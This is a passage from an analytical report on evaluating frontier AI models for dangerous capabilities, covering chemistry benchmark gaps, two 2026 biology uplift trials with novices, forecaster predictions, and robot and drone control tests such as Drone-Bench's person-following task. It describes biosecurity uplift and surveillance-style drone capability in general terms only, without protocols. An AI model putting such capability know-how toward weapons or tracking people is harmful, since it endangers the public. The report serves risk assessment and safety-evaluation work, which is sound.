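Public evidence on other weapons is much more limited than on biological ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons. Its chemistry section has 412 questions, about a quarter as many as its biology section, and nearly a third of them cover general knowledge. A score of 60 per cent on the chemistry section has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the section can detect only fairly large differences between models.

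Some evidence comes from ordinary chemistry. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and carried them out on automated equipment. It also describes researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery model and within hours generated a list of tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. The drug-discovery model was a specialised model, not a chatbot, and the list doesn't show that anyone could make the molecules. Neither result establishes how much a frontier model would help someone seeking a chemical weapon.

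The safety documents of 2026 add few tests of nuclear or radiological knowledge. xAI lists seven tests of biological and chemical capability for Grok 4.6, most of them about biology, and names none for nuclear or radiological weapons. It separately tests whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a model that refuses may still know the answers.

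Other developers report a single rating for several kinds of weapon. According to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as "High" in a combined biological and chemical category, while Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below a critical level that covers all four kinds. A combined rating may rest almost entirely on biology, and readers can't tell from the rating alone whether anyone looked for a chemical danger or found one.

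Secrecy probably explains part of the gap in published results, since most countries with nuclear weapons classify the details. The gap may also matter less for nuclear weapons, because an attacker would still need fissile material, which no model can supply. That argument is weaker for chemical weapons, whose ingredients are often easier to obtain, and a lack of published results does not mean that models are bad at chemistry.

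### Why developers still use these tests

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that most frontier developers publish safety tests with their models, including tests of chemical and biological misuse. In Ho and Berg's 2025 review, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to repeat, and Ho and Berg consider them the only type of evaluation whose results are easy to compare across companies and over time. Marshall and colleagues say that trials with people are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace benchmarks.

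The most serious objection is that a written answer requires no hands-on skill, and someone who understands an instruction perfectly may still be unable to carry it out without practice. Ho and Berg take this seriously but think critics may exaggerate it, since expert virologists don't seem to rate manual skill as much more important than other obstacles. Some of what people learn only in a laboratory can also be put into words, and the VCT was designed to measure that knowledge.

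Current tests also reveal little about whether someone could get equipment and materials without attracting attention. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to a laboratory, so this obstacle would stop only some attackers. No test of a model can show how many people would try to cause harm.

These objections apply mainly to treating a high score as proof of danger. A low score is still fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Models that score highly need to be assessed in another way. Ho and Berg suggest regular laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, which would leave the written tests to cover models released in between.

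## Controlled trials of AI help with biology tasks

Models can outscore virologists on written questions, but that doesn't show whether someone who knows little biology would do better with a model's help. In February 2026, researchers published two large trials that tested this on novices, and the results seem to conflict. AI helped novices working at a computer give several times as many correct answers, but novices working in a laboratory did no better with it on the main measure.

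Both trials offered the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the contrast.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57: ten mostly from the arts and social sciences, and 47 with a technical background | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
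| Main measure | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| Success with AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |

### The computer-based trial

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, ran this trial with SecureBio and others. Participants answered questions from six collections, including the Virology Capabilities Test, or worked on programming problems from two more, including ABC-Bench. Everyone could search the internet, but they could use AI models only when assigned to.

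Novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95 per cent interval (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12 to 27 per cent with AI, so the gain is large even at the low end.

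On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. Virologists working without AI had scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the comparison was uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on several of the same tests.

The same ten participants answered all the questions in the six written collections, so the evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of tasks suggests. Participants alternated between working with and without AI from task to task. This compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but ten people may not be typical of novices, and some had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them.

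Even so, novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Novices with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where they scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent.

AI did not help people with a long virology problem. They scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without it. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, so the people without AI already had the most useful source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

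The researchers report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is a weak measure of how well safeguards work, because it also counts people who never asked for anything a model would refuse.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus but use harmless materials. They had a goal for each task but no instructions.

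The researchers randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so those filters can't explain a poor result. The graders did not know which group the work came from.

The main measure, registered before the trial, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people did so without AI and four with it, a difference too small to be evidence that AI made people worse.

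#### What the trial could detect

When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give the trial 90 per cent statistical power, meaning a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it existed.

The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI. A standard approximation shows what the trial could detect at that rate. If *p*₀ is the success rate without AI, *p*₁ the rate with it and *n* the number of people in each group, the smallest reliably detectable rise satisfies

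$$p_1 - p_0 = (1.645 + 1.282)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The number 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent in a test that looks only for improvement, and 1.282 sets the power at 90 per cent. Both match the researchers' plan. With *p*₀ = 5/76 = 0.066 and *n* = 76, a value of *p*₁ = 0.23 solves the equation:

$$2.927\sqrt{\frac{0.061 + 0.177}{76}} \approx 0.164 = 0.23 - 0.066$$

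The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* could reliably detect a rise in the success rate only if it went from 6.6 per cent to about 23 per cent or more, three and a half times the original rate. At 80 per cent power, it could detect a rise to 20 per cent. The paper reports a calculated 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent.

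The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant difference. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13 per cent.

The results rule out a fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of a change worth detecting, but not a doubling. The 95 per cent interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. A fivefold uplift would have put the AI group at 33 per cent, far outside both intervals.

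#### The pooled estimate

To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks, adding a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA to the core three. Their statistical model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, so each task contributes some information about the others. It also allows for differences in skill between people.

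| Comparison | Ratio of success with AI to success without | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks, counted directly | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The often-quoted figure of 1.4 is the estimated ratio for a single typical task. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio for such a task lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is also plausible.

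The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled results, which is reassuring. But the estimate for the core sequence is above 1 only because the model also uses other results, including tasks on which the AI group did better. If AI helps people get through easy work but does little for them on the hardest part, pooling will make it look more useful than it is.

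A ratio for a "typical" task also hides the limit on how much AI can raise success on a task that most people pass without it. Since 78 per cent of the internet group passed the warm-up, the success rate with AI could have been at most 1.3 times as high.

#### Partial progress

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
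| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is growing cells (P = 0.059), where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in that task was significant, with 80 per cent succeeding with AI and 63 per cent without. That result deserves less weight, because people who stay to the end are no longer a random sample and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

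The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a difference at an early step can produce differences at later ones. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. But the same share of each group, 13 per cent, reached a halfway milestone that the researchers had registered in advance for the virus task.

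I find the overall pattern fairly convincing evidence that AI helps somewhat, particularly with getting started, but there is little evidence from it on whether AI helps people finish.

Multiplying average success rates to estimate the risk of a whole plot can badly underestimate how many people would complete every step. Multiplying the three core rates assumes that success on one task is unrelated to success on the others, and it predicts that about one person in the internet group and one or two in the AI group would finish. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group actually did. Success was concentrated in a few people who did well at everything, partly because participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt the virus.

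### Why the results differ

Chance is not a good explanation for the difference between the computer-based and laboratory results, because their intervals barely overlap. The computer-based result corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4 to 5.3, while the pooled laboratory ratio for a typical task is 0.74 to 2.62.

Manual skill doesn't explain the difference between the two trials very well, even though only the laboratory trial required it. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling, yet AI came closest to a clear benefit on that task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials at a computer, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. There is some evidence for the manual skill explanation, since both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and watching someone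 do a procedure may well teach more than reading about it.

In the computer-based trial, by contrast, people solving a DNA design problem from ABC-Bench scored 78 per cent with AI and 17 per cent without. The trials used different problems, but the results suggest that who asks the question, and how, may matter as much as whether the work is physical. The people who solved the ABC-Bench problem could program, and they started from a precise problem written by an expert, which they could presumably paste into the model. A laboratory novice whose cells are dying first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it.

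Many of the laboratory participants do not seem to have used the models well. They had four hours of training in using AI and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask about a failed experiment. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

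The trial provides no direct evidence that using AI better would have improved the results, though it might have. People who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only a correlation, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a non-verbal reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of growing the cells, a difference about as large as that between people with and without AI.

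The outcome measures also differ. Participants in the computer-based trial earned credit for each correct answer, while those in the laboratory trial had to complete three long tasks before a deadline to count as a success. A laboratory participant who finished two tasks with AI but would have finished only one without it would still count as a failure. With more time, the AI group's early progress might have led to more completions, or the internet group might have caught up.

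Neither trial closely reproduces what an attacker would face. In the laboratory trial, participants didn't have to obtain equipment or combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier. But they couldn't email an expert or post on a forum, and they had only eight weeks. A determined person could get round those limits with or without AI, so it isn't clear whether the trial overstates or understates how much difference AI makes.

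### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
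|---|---:|---:|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, but the groups were so small that this ranking is suggestive at best. The virologists overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn.

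Despite its low power, the trial showed that experts had overestimated the effect of AI. Their median forecast was a gain of 15 percentage points, and the trial's interval excludes any gain above 6.9 points.

The results changed the forecasters' view of the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

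They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate then rose to 0.7 per cent, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. It seems reasonable that the risk would rise less than laboratory success, because the trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

### Novices or trained biologists

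Both trials tested novices, and biosecurity researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to test.

The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. In Righetti's main AI scenario, another 2 million science and engineering graduates become able to make a virus, but only another 30,000 experienced biologists do. If one in a million people in each group tried each year, the graduates would make two attempts a year and the biologists one every 33 years.

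The opposing argument is that trained people will benefit sooner than novices and do more damage. They know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so even a mediocre model might help them solve the one problem that had stopped them. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning late. Proponents also cite past attackers. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had graduate degrees in science, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

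The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look. If only trained people could attempt such attacks in the past, nearly all past attackers would be trained, regardless of who might want to try once AI made it easier. The argument about timing is stronger. It doesn't conflict with the argument about numbers, because novices could account for most of the eventual risk even if trained people provided the first sign of it.

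However, neither trial can show whether trained people benefit first. The laboratory trial had no experts, and the experts in the computer-based trial worked only without AI. Earlier public studies with human participants mostly tested written planning and looking up information. The few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most about ten participants.

Other evidence concerns what models can contribute to research. In a test by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory procedure and revised them over several rounds of experiments. This suggests that a model can offer useful ideas to people who know how to carry them out, but the test did not measure how much the model improves trained biologists' performance.

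A trial could measure how much AI helps expert biologists by giving each one two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. Half would use AI on the first task and half on the second. Comparing each person's two results would matter more for experts than for novices, because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of experience can both count as experts. The hard part would be finding two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't prepare people for the other.

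### Running the next trial

METR, a research organisation that helped run the laboratory trial, has published lessons from it. The most pressing is that a trial can take longer than the days or few weeks a developer usually has between finishing a model and releasing it. Four frontier models came out while this trial was under way. Like Ho and Berg, METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, which would also show whether benchmarks still predict what people can do.

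This would leave each new model without its own trial for some months. METR accepts this delay for models whose safeguards a developer can tighten later, provided misuse in the meantime is unlikely, but not for releases that nobody can undo, which would include published weights.

The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's figures of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. This comparison makes trials look slightly better value than they are, since anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model at low cost. METR considers skilled staff the main constraint, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year.

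METR also says that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone can choose freely among the models, as they could in this trial, but then nobody can tell which model helped. Comparing models would require a separate, large enough group for each one.

Trials with experts will be harder still, because teams of specialists are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and dangerous topics need closer supervision. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

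As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have used 2026 models. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the laboratory trial would find. After seeing the first results, the forecasters gave a median of 7 per cent success with AI in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If the 2030 forecast is right and 6.6 per cent succeed without AI, the same trial would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference.

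A larger trial would help, and so would measuring a task that more novices can complete. If 55 per cent complete a task without AI, as with growing cells, 76 people per group are enough to detect a rise to about 77 per cent. That is 1.4 times the rate without AI, whereas the rate for the full sequence would have to be 3.5 times as high to be detected. However, growing cells is a less direct measure of the danger, because someone who can do it may still be unable to make a virus. Researchers could register both measures in advance and keep the tasks the same across trials so that they can combine the results.

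## Tests of robot and drone control

In the biology trials, people had to carry out the AI's suggestions themselves. A model that controls a robot can act by itself, so most robot tests measure what the model does alone rather than how much it helps a person. These tests are also easier to run, because researchers don't need a safe substitute for a task like walking across a room and can repeat it hundreds of times in a simulator.

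A model's score depends heavily on how researchers connect the model to the robot. The same model can fail to make a robot dog stand up in one test and steer the dog to a target in another.

### Control interfaces

A walking robot stays upright because a computer corrects its motors dozens of times a second. Most commercial robot dogs can use a pretrained movement controller to do this, a neural network that turns a simple command, such as a speed and a direction, into movements of every joint. A language model can give instructions to such a controller, write a new one, train a new one, or try to move the joints itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested all four control interfaces.

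| Control interface | What the language model does | What controls the robot from moment to moment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every motor force or small movement | The language model |
| Code control | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | The program |
| Training a controller | Sets the goals and schedule for a small neural network that learns by trial and error | The newly trained network |
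| Supervising a pretrained controller | Sends simple instructions, or approves and changes proposed movements | Mostly the pretrained controller |

To walk a robot dog to a table using a pretrained controller, a model has to recognise the table in the camera image, turn the dog until the table is straight ahead, and send the command to walk forward. If the model controls the dog directly, it has to set 12 joint motors, check what happened, and set them again before the dog tips over. A model with good vision but a poor grasp of balance will therefore do badly under direct control, even if it seems capable with the pretrained controller.

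Code control avoids part of the difficulty because the model can write the program slowly, and the program then reacts at a computer's speed. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes an early example. An AI model wrote all the code for a drone's command station, which the researchers used to fly a real drone.

### Anthropic's robotics suite

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly in a simulator. The robots included a balancing pendulum, a robot dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 joints, and a fixed arm in a kitchen.

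The composite score ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. It averages normalised results across robots and tasks, so 0.389 does not mean Mythos Preview succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The average also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Adding a second humanoid would probably have lowered every model's score.

The composite score leaves out the tasks in which models steered the dog through a pretrained controller. These are among the most realistic tests, because anyone who wanted a robot dog to go somewhere would use that interface. Berman and colleagues scored them separately out of 100, and Mythos Preview reached 54 in its best setting, compared with about 40 for Claude Opus 4.6.

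#### Legged robots

When Opus 4.6 controlled the dog directly, it could keep the dog balanced but could not get it to stand up. Models did better when they wrote code. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote programs that balanced the dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But these abilities were fragile, and Opus 4.6 never got the dog up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

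No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Most models had 35 attempts at each task of this kind, and a model that could succeed one time in twelve would still fail all 35 about 5 per cent of the time. The test could have missed a slight ability in one model, but bad luck is unlikely to explain why every model failed. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, models did get better at balancing a humanoid that was already upright.

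#### The robot arm

The arm tests used kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, models used camera images to choose each movement of the gripper. They succeeded in 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts, so its true rate could be from about 3 to 10 per cent.

Berman and colleagues also measured how often models touched and grasped the right object, to detect progress before models could complete whole tasks. Opus 4.6 scored much higher on these measures than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes. Partial scores can therefore show that models are improving but rank the best ones in the wrong order.

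A simple tool made more difference than any change of model. It let the model move a small cross over the image from the gripper's camera and find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they sound just as useful. A developer that had tried only those would have concluded that better vision tools made little difference, and would have missed most of what Mythos Preview could do on these tasks.

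The language models then worked with MolmoAct, a pretrained controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They could accept, change or replace each movement. Every language model did far better on these tasks than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled the controller too often.

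By contrast, several language models improved on MolmoAct's performance on three new tasks that it could not complete alone, although only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of them. Each model had just 36 attempts.

Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do in a robotic system. That seems right for walking and for new tasks. But on the familiar arm tasks, the ability came from the controller, and a user would have got better results without the language model. To judge the risk, an evaluator needs to know how the controller performs both alone and with the model.

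### What pausing the simulator does to the results

Without extra reasoning, current models produce between 0.2 and 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second. In the time a model takes to produce one command, the robot needs

$$83 \times 2.5 \approx 208 \quad\text{to}\quad 83 \times 5 = 415$$

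of them. A real robot would be on the floor long before the second command arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulator after each command, so that a falling robot hung motionless in the air until the model had decided what to do next.

The direct-control results for legged robots are therefore an upper bound. They show roughly what these models could do if they ran 200 to 400 times faster, so the successes don't show that any of the models could balance a real robot this way today. No model got the humanoid up, even with as much time as it needed between movements, so speed can't be the only obstacle. Longer reasoning made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse.

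The researchers also paused the simulator while models wrote code, but this distorts the results much less. A real robot can lie on the floor while a model writes its program, and the program doesn't have to wait for the model once it is running.

According to the study's appendix, the simulator kept running in the arm tests because a fixed arm doesn't fall over while it waits. Mythos Preview's 5.5 per cent with the arm is therefore closer to what real hardware might achieve than the dog's balance under direct control is. The composite score averages both kinds of result, so it doesn't correspond to performance at any particular speed.

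Pausing is still a sensible choice for tracking risk. If a model failed only because it was too slow, an unpaused test would show complete failure until faster computers arrived, and then sudden success. A paused test would show the underlying ability earlier. Publishing unpaused results as well would be even more useful, because the difference would show how much performance depends on speed.

Berman and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot dog with a pretrained controller. None of the models could steer it through one lap of the office corridors using only its camera. They missed turns, or acted as if they had turned when they hadn't. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. These runs were too few to calculate success rates, but models made similar mistakes in the simulator, where they also kept losing track of the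 robot's position.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is one of the few robot studies that measured how much AI helps people. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with a handheld controller, then with its own program, and finally without human steering. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge.

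The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest method because it believed incorrect information online, and made little progress until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

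The experiment had only eight participants, and because they worked in teams, it produced just one result with Claude and one without. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would have had an even chance of being faster. One person who happened to know about network connections could have accounted for much of the gap between the teams.

The set-up also biased the result in both directions. The hint helped the team without Claude, which narrowed the gap. But all the participants used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic acknowledges that suddenly losing it probably made the gap larger than it would be for other people. The experiment gives a good idea of where AI might help with an unfamiliar robot, but it is a poor estimate of the size of that help.

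#### Claude without the team

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks without people, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone in three trials, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

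| | Time for the four tasks both teams completed |
|---|---:|
| Team without Claude (2025) | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude (2025) | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone (2026, average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on these four tasks, and about 22 times as fast on a set of five that included one the other team never finished. The comparison still rests on a single team, but chance is much less likely to explain a factor of 19 than a factor of two.

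Whether a model can connect to the robot alone may be a better measure of the change than speed, because someone who wants to misuse a robot probably doesn't mind whether connecting to it takes ten minutes or three hours. Opus 4.1 couldn't connect alone in 2025, but less than a year later Opus 4.7 did so in minutes.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People had managed this with a handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better tools, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test low-level control, because the dog's own controller did the walking in every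 task.

Much of the progress was in connecting to unfamiliar equipment, which may become easier even without better models. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) describes a common interface that would let any model operate compatible laboratory and factory equipment as soon as it is unpacked. If manufacturers adopt it, older models may be able to use machines they couldn't connect to before, and a developer that tests only its new models would miss this.

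### Drone-Bench

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* had models write software for a drone that finds a particular person in an office and follows them, which is closer to real misuse than the task with a robot dog and a beach ball. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on practical tasks, divided this task into five sub-tasks and built a simulated version of each, creating a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

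| Sub-task | What the model's code has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map from its camera image |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it |
| Detect | Find the person in the video, using a photo of their face |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance |

Drone-Bench has models control the drone by writing code because letting them choose each movement failed. In a discussion of the benchmark's announcement, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon explained that models were very bad at choosing each movement and that this method made the drone too slow to follow anyone.

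Andon's staff, who know AI well but are not full-time roboticists, set the standard by writing their own solution to each sub-task with the help of AI coding tools. A model's score is its performance as a percentage of their solution's, and it passes at 100% or more. Drone specialists might have set a higher standard, which would have lowered every score. But Andon also used its five solutions to fly a real drone and completed the whole task, so they are good enough to work in at least one office.

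#### Results

Andon tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally did better on every sub-task. Fable 5 performed best overall, and with its results included, the top scores passed Andon's standard on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the best score was about 47 per cent.

Those results come from the best of ten runs. In its average run, Fable 5 met the standard on only three sub-tasks. Its average performance was about as good as the best runs of earlier models at the beginning of 2026, so reliable performance lagged about six months behind occasional success. If that gap persists, developers would have about half a year after an occasional success to prepare for reliable performance. But the estimate comes from one benchmark and a few generations of models, and one good run is enough for a user who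 can tolerate several crashes.

Andon also ran Fable 5's code on the real drone. The drone followed a person more closely than it did with Andon's own code, but it couldn't get from one room to another. Errors in the map carried over into later steps, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

### How splitting a task gives earlier warning

As with the steps of a weapons plot, the chances of completing each step of a robot task multiply. If five steps each work 90 per cent of the time, regardless of the others, the chance of completing the whole task is

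$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59 per cent. The same calculation for other invented odds shows why progress on a long task can look sudden.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all five work |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

An evaluator who tested only the whole task would see almost no improvement while the success rate on each step rose from near zero to 50 per cent. The success rate on the whole task would then rise from 3 to 59 per cent as the rate on each step went from 50 to 90 per cent.

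The jump is even sharper when one step is much weaker than the others. If four steps each work 95 per cent of the time and the fifth works only 5 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts. Raising the fifth step to 95 per cent increases this to 77 per cent. Drone-Bench seems to be in roughly this position, with Reconstruct as the weak step. Anthropic and Andon Labs argue that testing the steps separately makes surprises less likely, which is an advantage over reporting only that the drone crashed into a wall.

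Like the ABC-Bench scores, the Drone-Bench scores can't be used in this calculation. They are percentages of Andon's standard, not probabilities. A score of 47 per cent on Reconstruct means that the map is about half as good as Andon's, and such a map might lead to a collision every time. A modest improvement in the score could then raise the success rate from zero to quite a high level, but the scores don't show where that jump would come. A model that scores 100 per cent is only as good as Andon's solution, which may sometimes fail too.

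The early warning also depends on whether the five steps are necessary. One reader of Andon's announcement thought the sequence too rigid, since a person looking for someone would just walk in and avoid obstacles. Andon's answer about slow and clumsy movements is convincing for a model that chooses every movement itself, but less so for code that builds its map during the flight. A model that wrote such code might complete the task while its Reconstruct score was still poor. A person could also supply the missing map, since misuse doesn't require the model to act alone.

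#### One office and mostly one developer

Andon tested one office layout with a limited number of people, and the drones flew slowly. It didn't test outdoors or in crowds. Details of the building can matter a great deal. In one submission, Fable 5 used the lines between the floor tiles to work out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees, an ingenious method that wouldn't work on carpet.

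Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes another Andon benchmark, a broader test of a related skill. Models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. A score of 0 is no better than random and 1 is a perfect plan, so these scores are not comparable with the 47 per cent on Reconstruct.

Anthropic took part in all three projects, and its own models scored highest in much of the testing. Bias is less of a concern with Drone-Bench, because Andon ran the tests and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark. In the robotics suite, Anthropic ran the tests itself, on its own models and other developers' models. It used the same prompts for all of them, but a prompt can suit one model better than another. Outsiders need the code to check how much such choices matter, and Anthropic had promised to release it but had not done so when it published the results.

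### Tests by other groups

Independent researchers have run several tests of drone control, and the results seem to conflict on how good models are. *DroneBench*, by the aerospace engineer Holder, describes a separate benchmark with nearly the same name. Holder asked models to write control software for simulated systems, estimate a drone's position from unreliable sensors, and train a controller that steers by camera images. Recent models succeeded more than half the time. Claude's success rate rose from roughly 20 to 60 per cent over about three months.

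By contrast, *MissionBench* found that none of 22 models could complete more than 35 per cent of 120 simulated missions, which included inspections and patrols. The control interface probably explains much of the difference. Holder's models wrote software and could test it before submitting it, whereas the models in *MissionBench* had to keep deciding where to go and what to report during the mission. The interface is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the missions were also longer and more varied.

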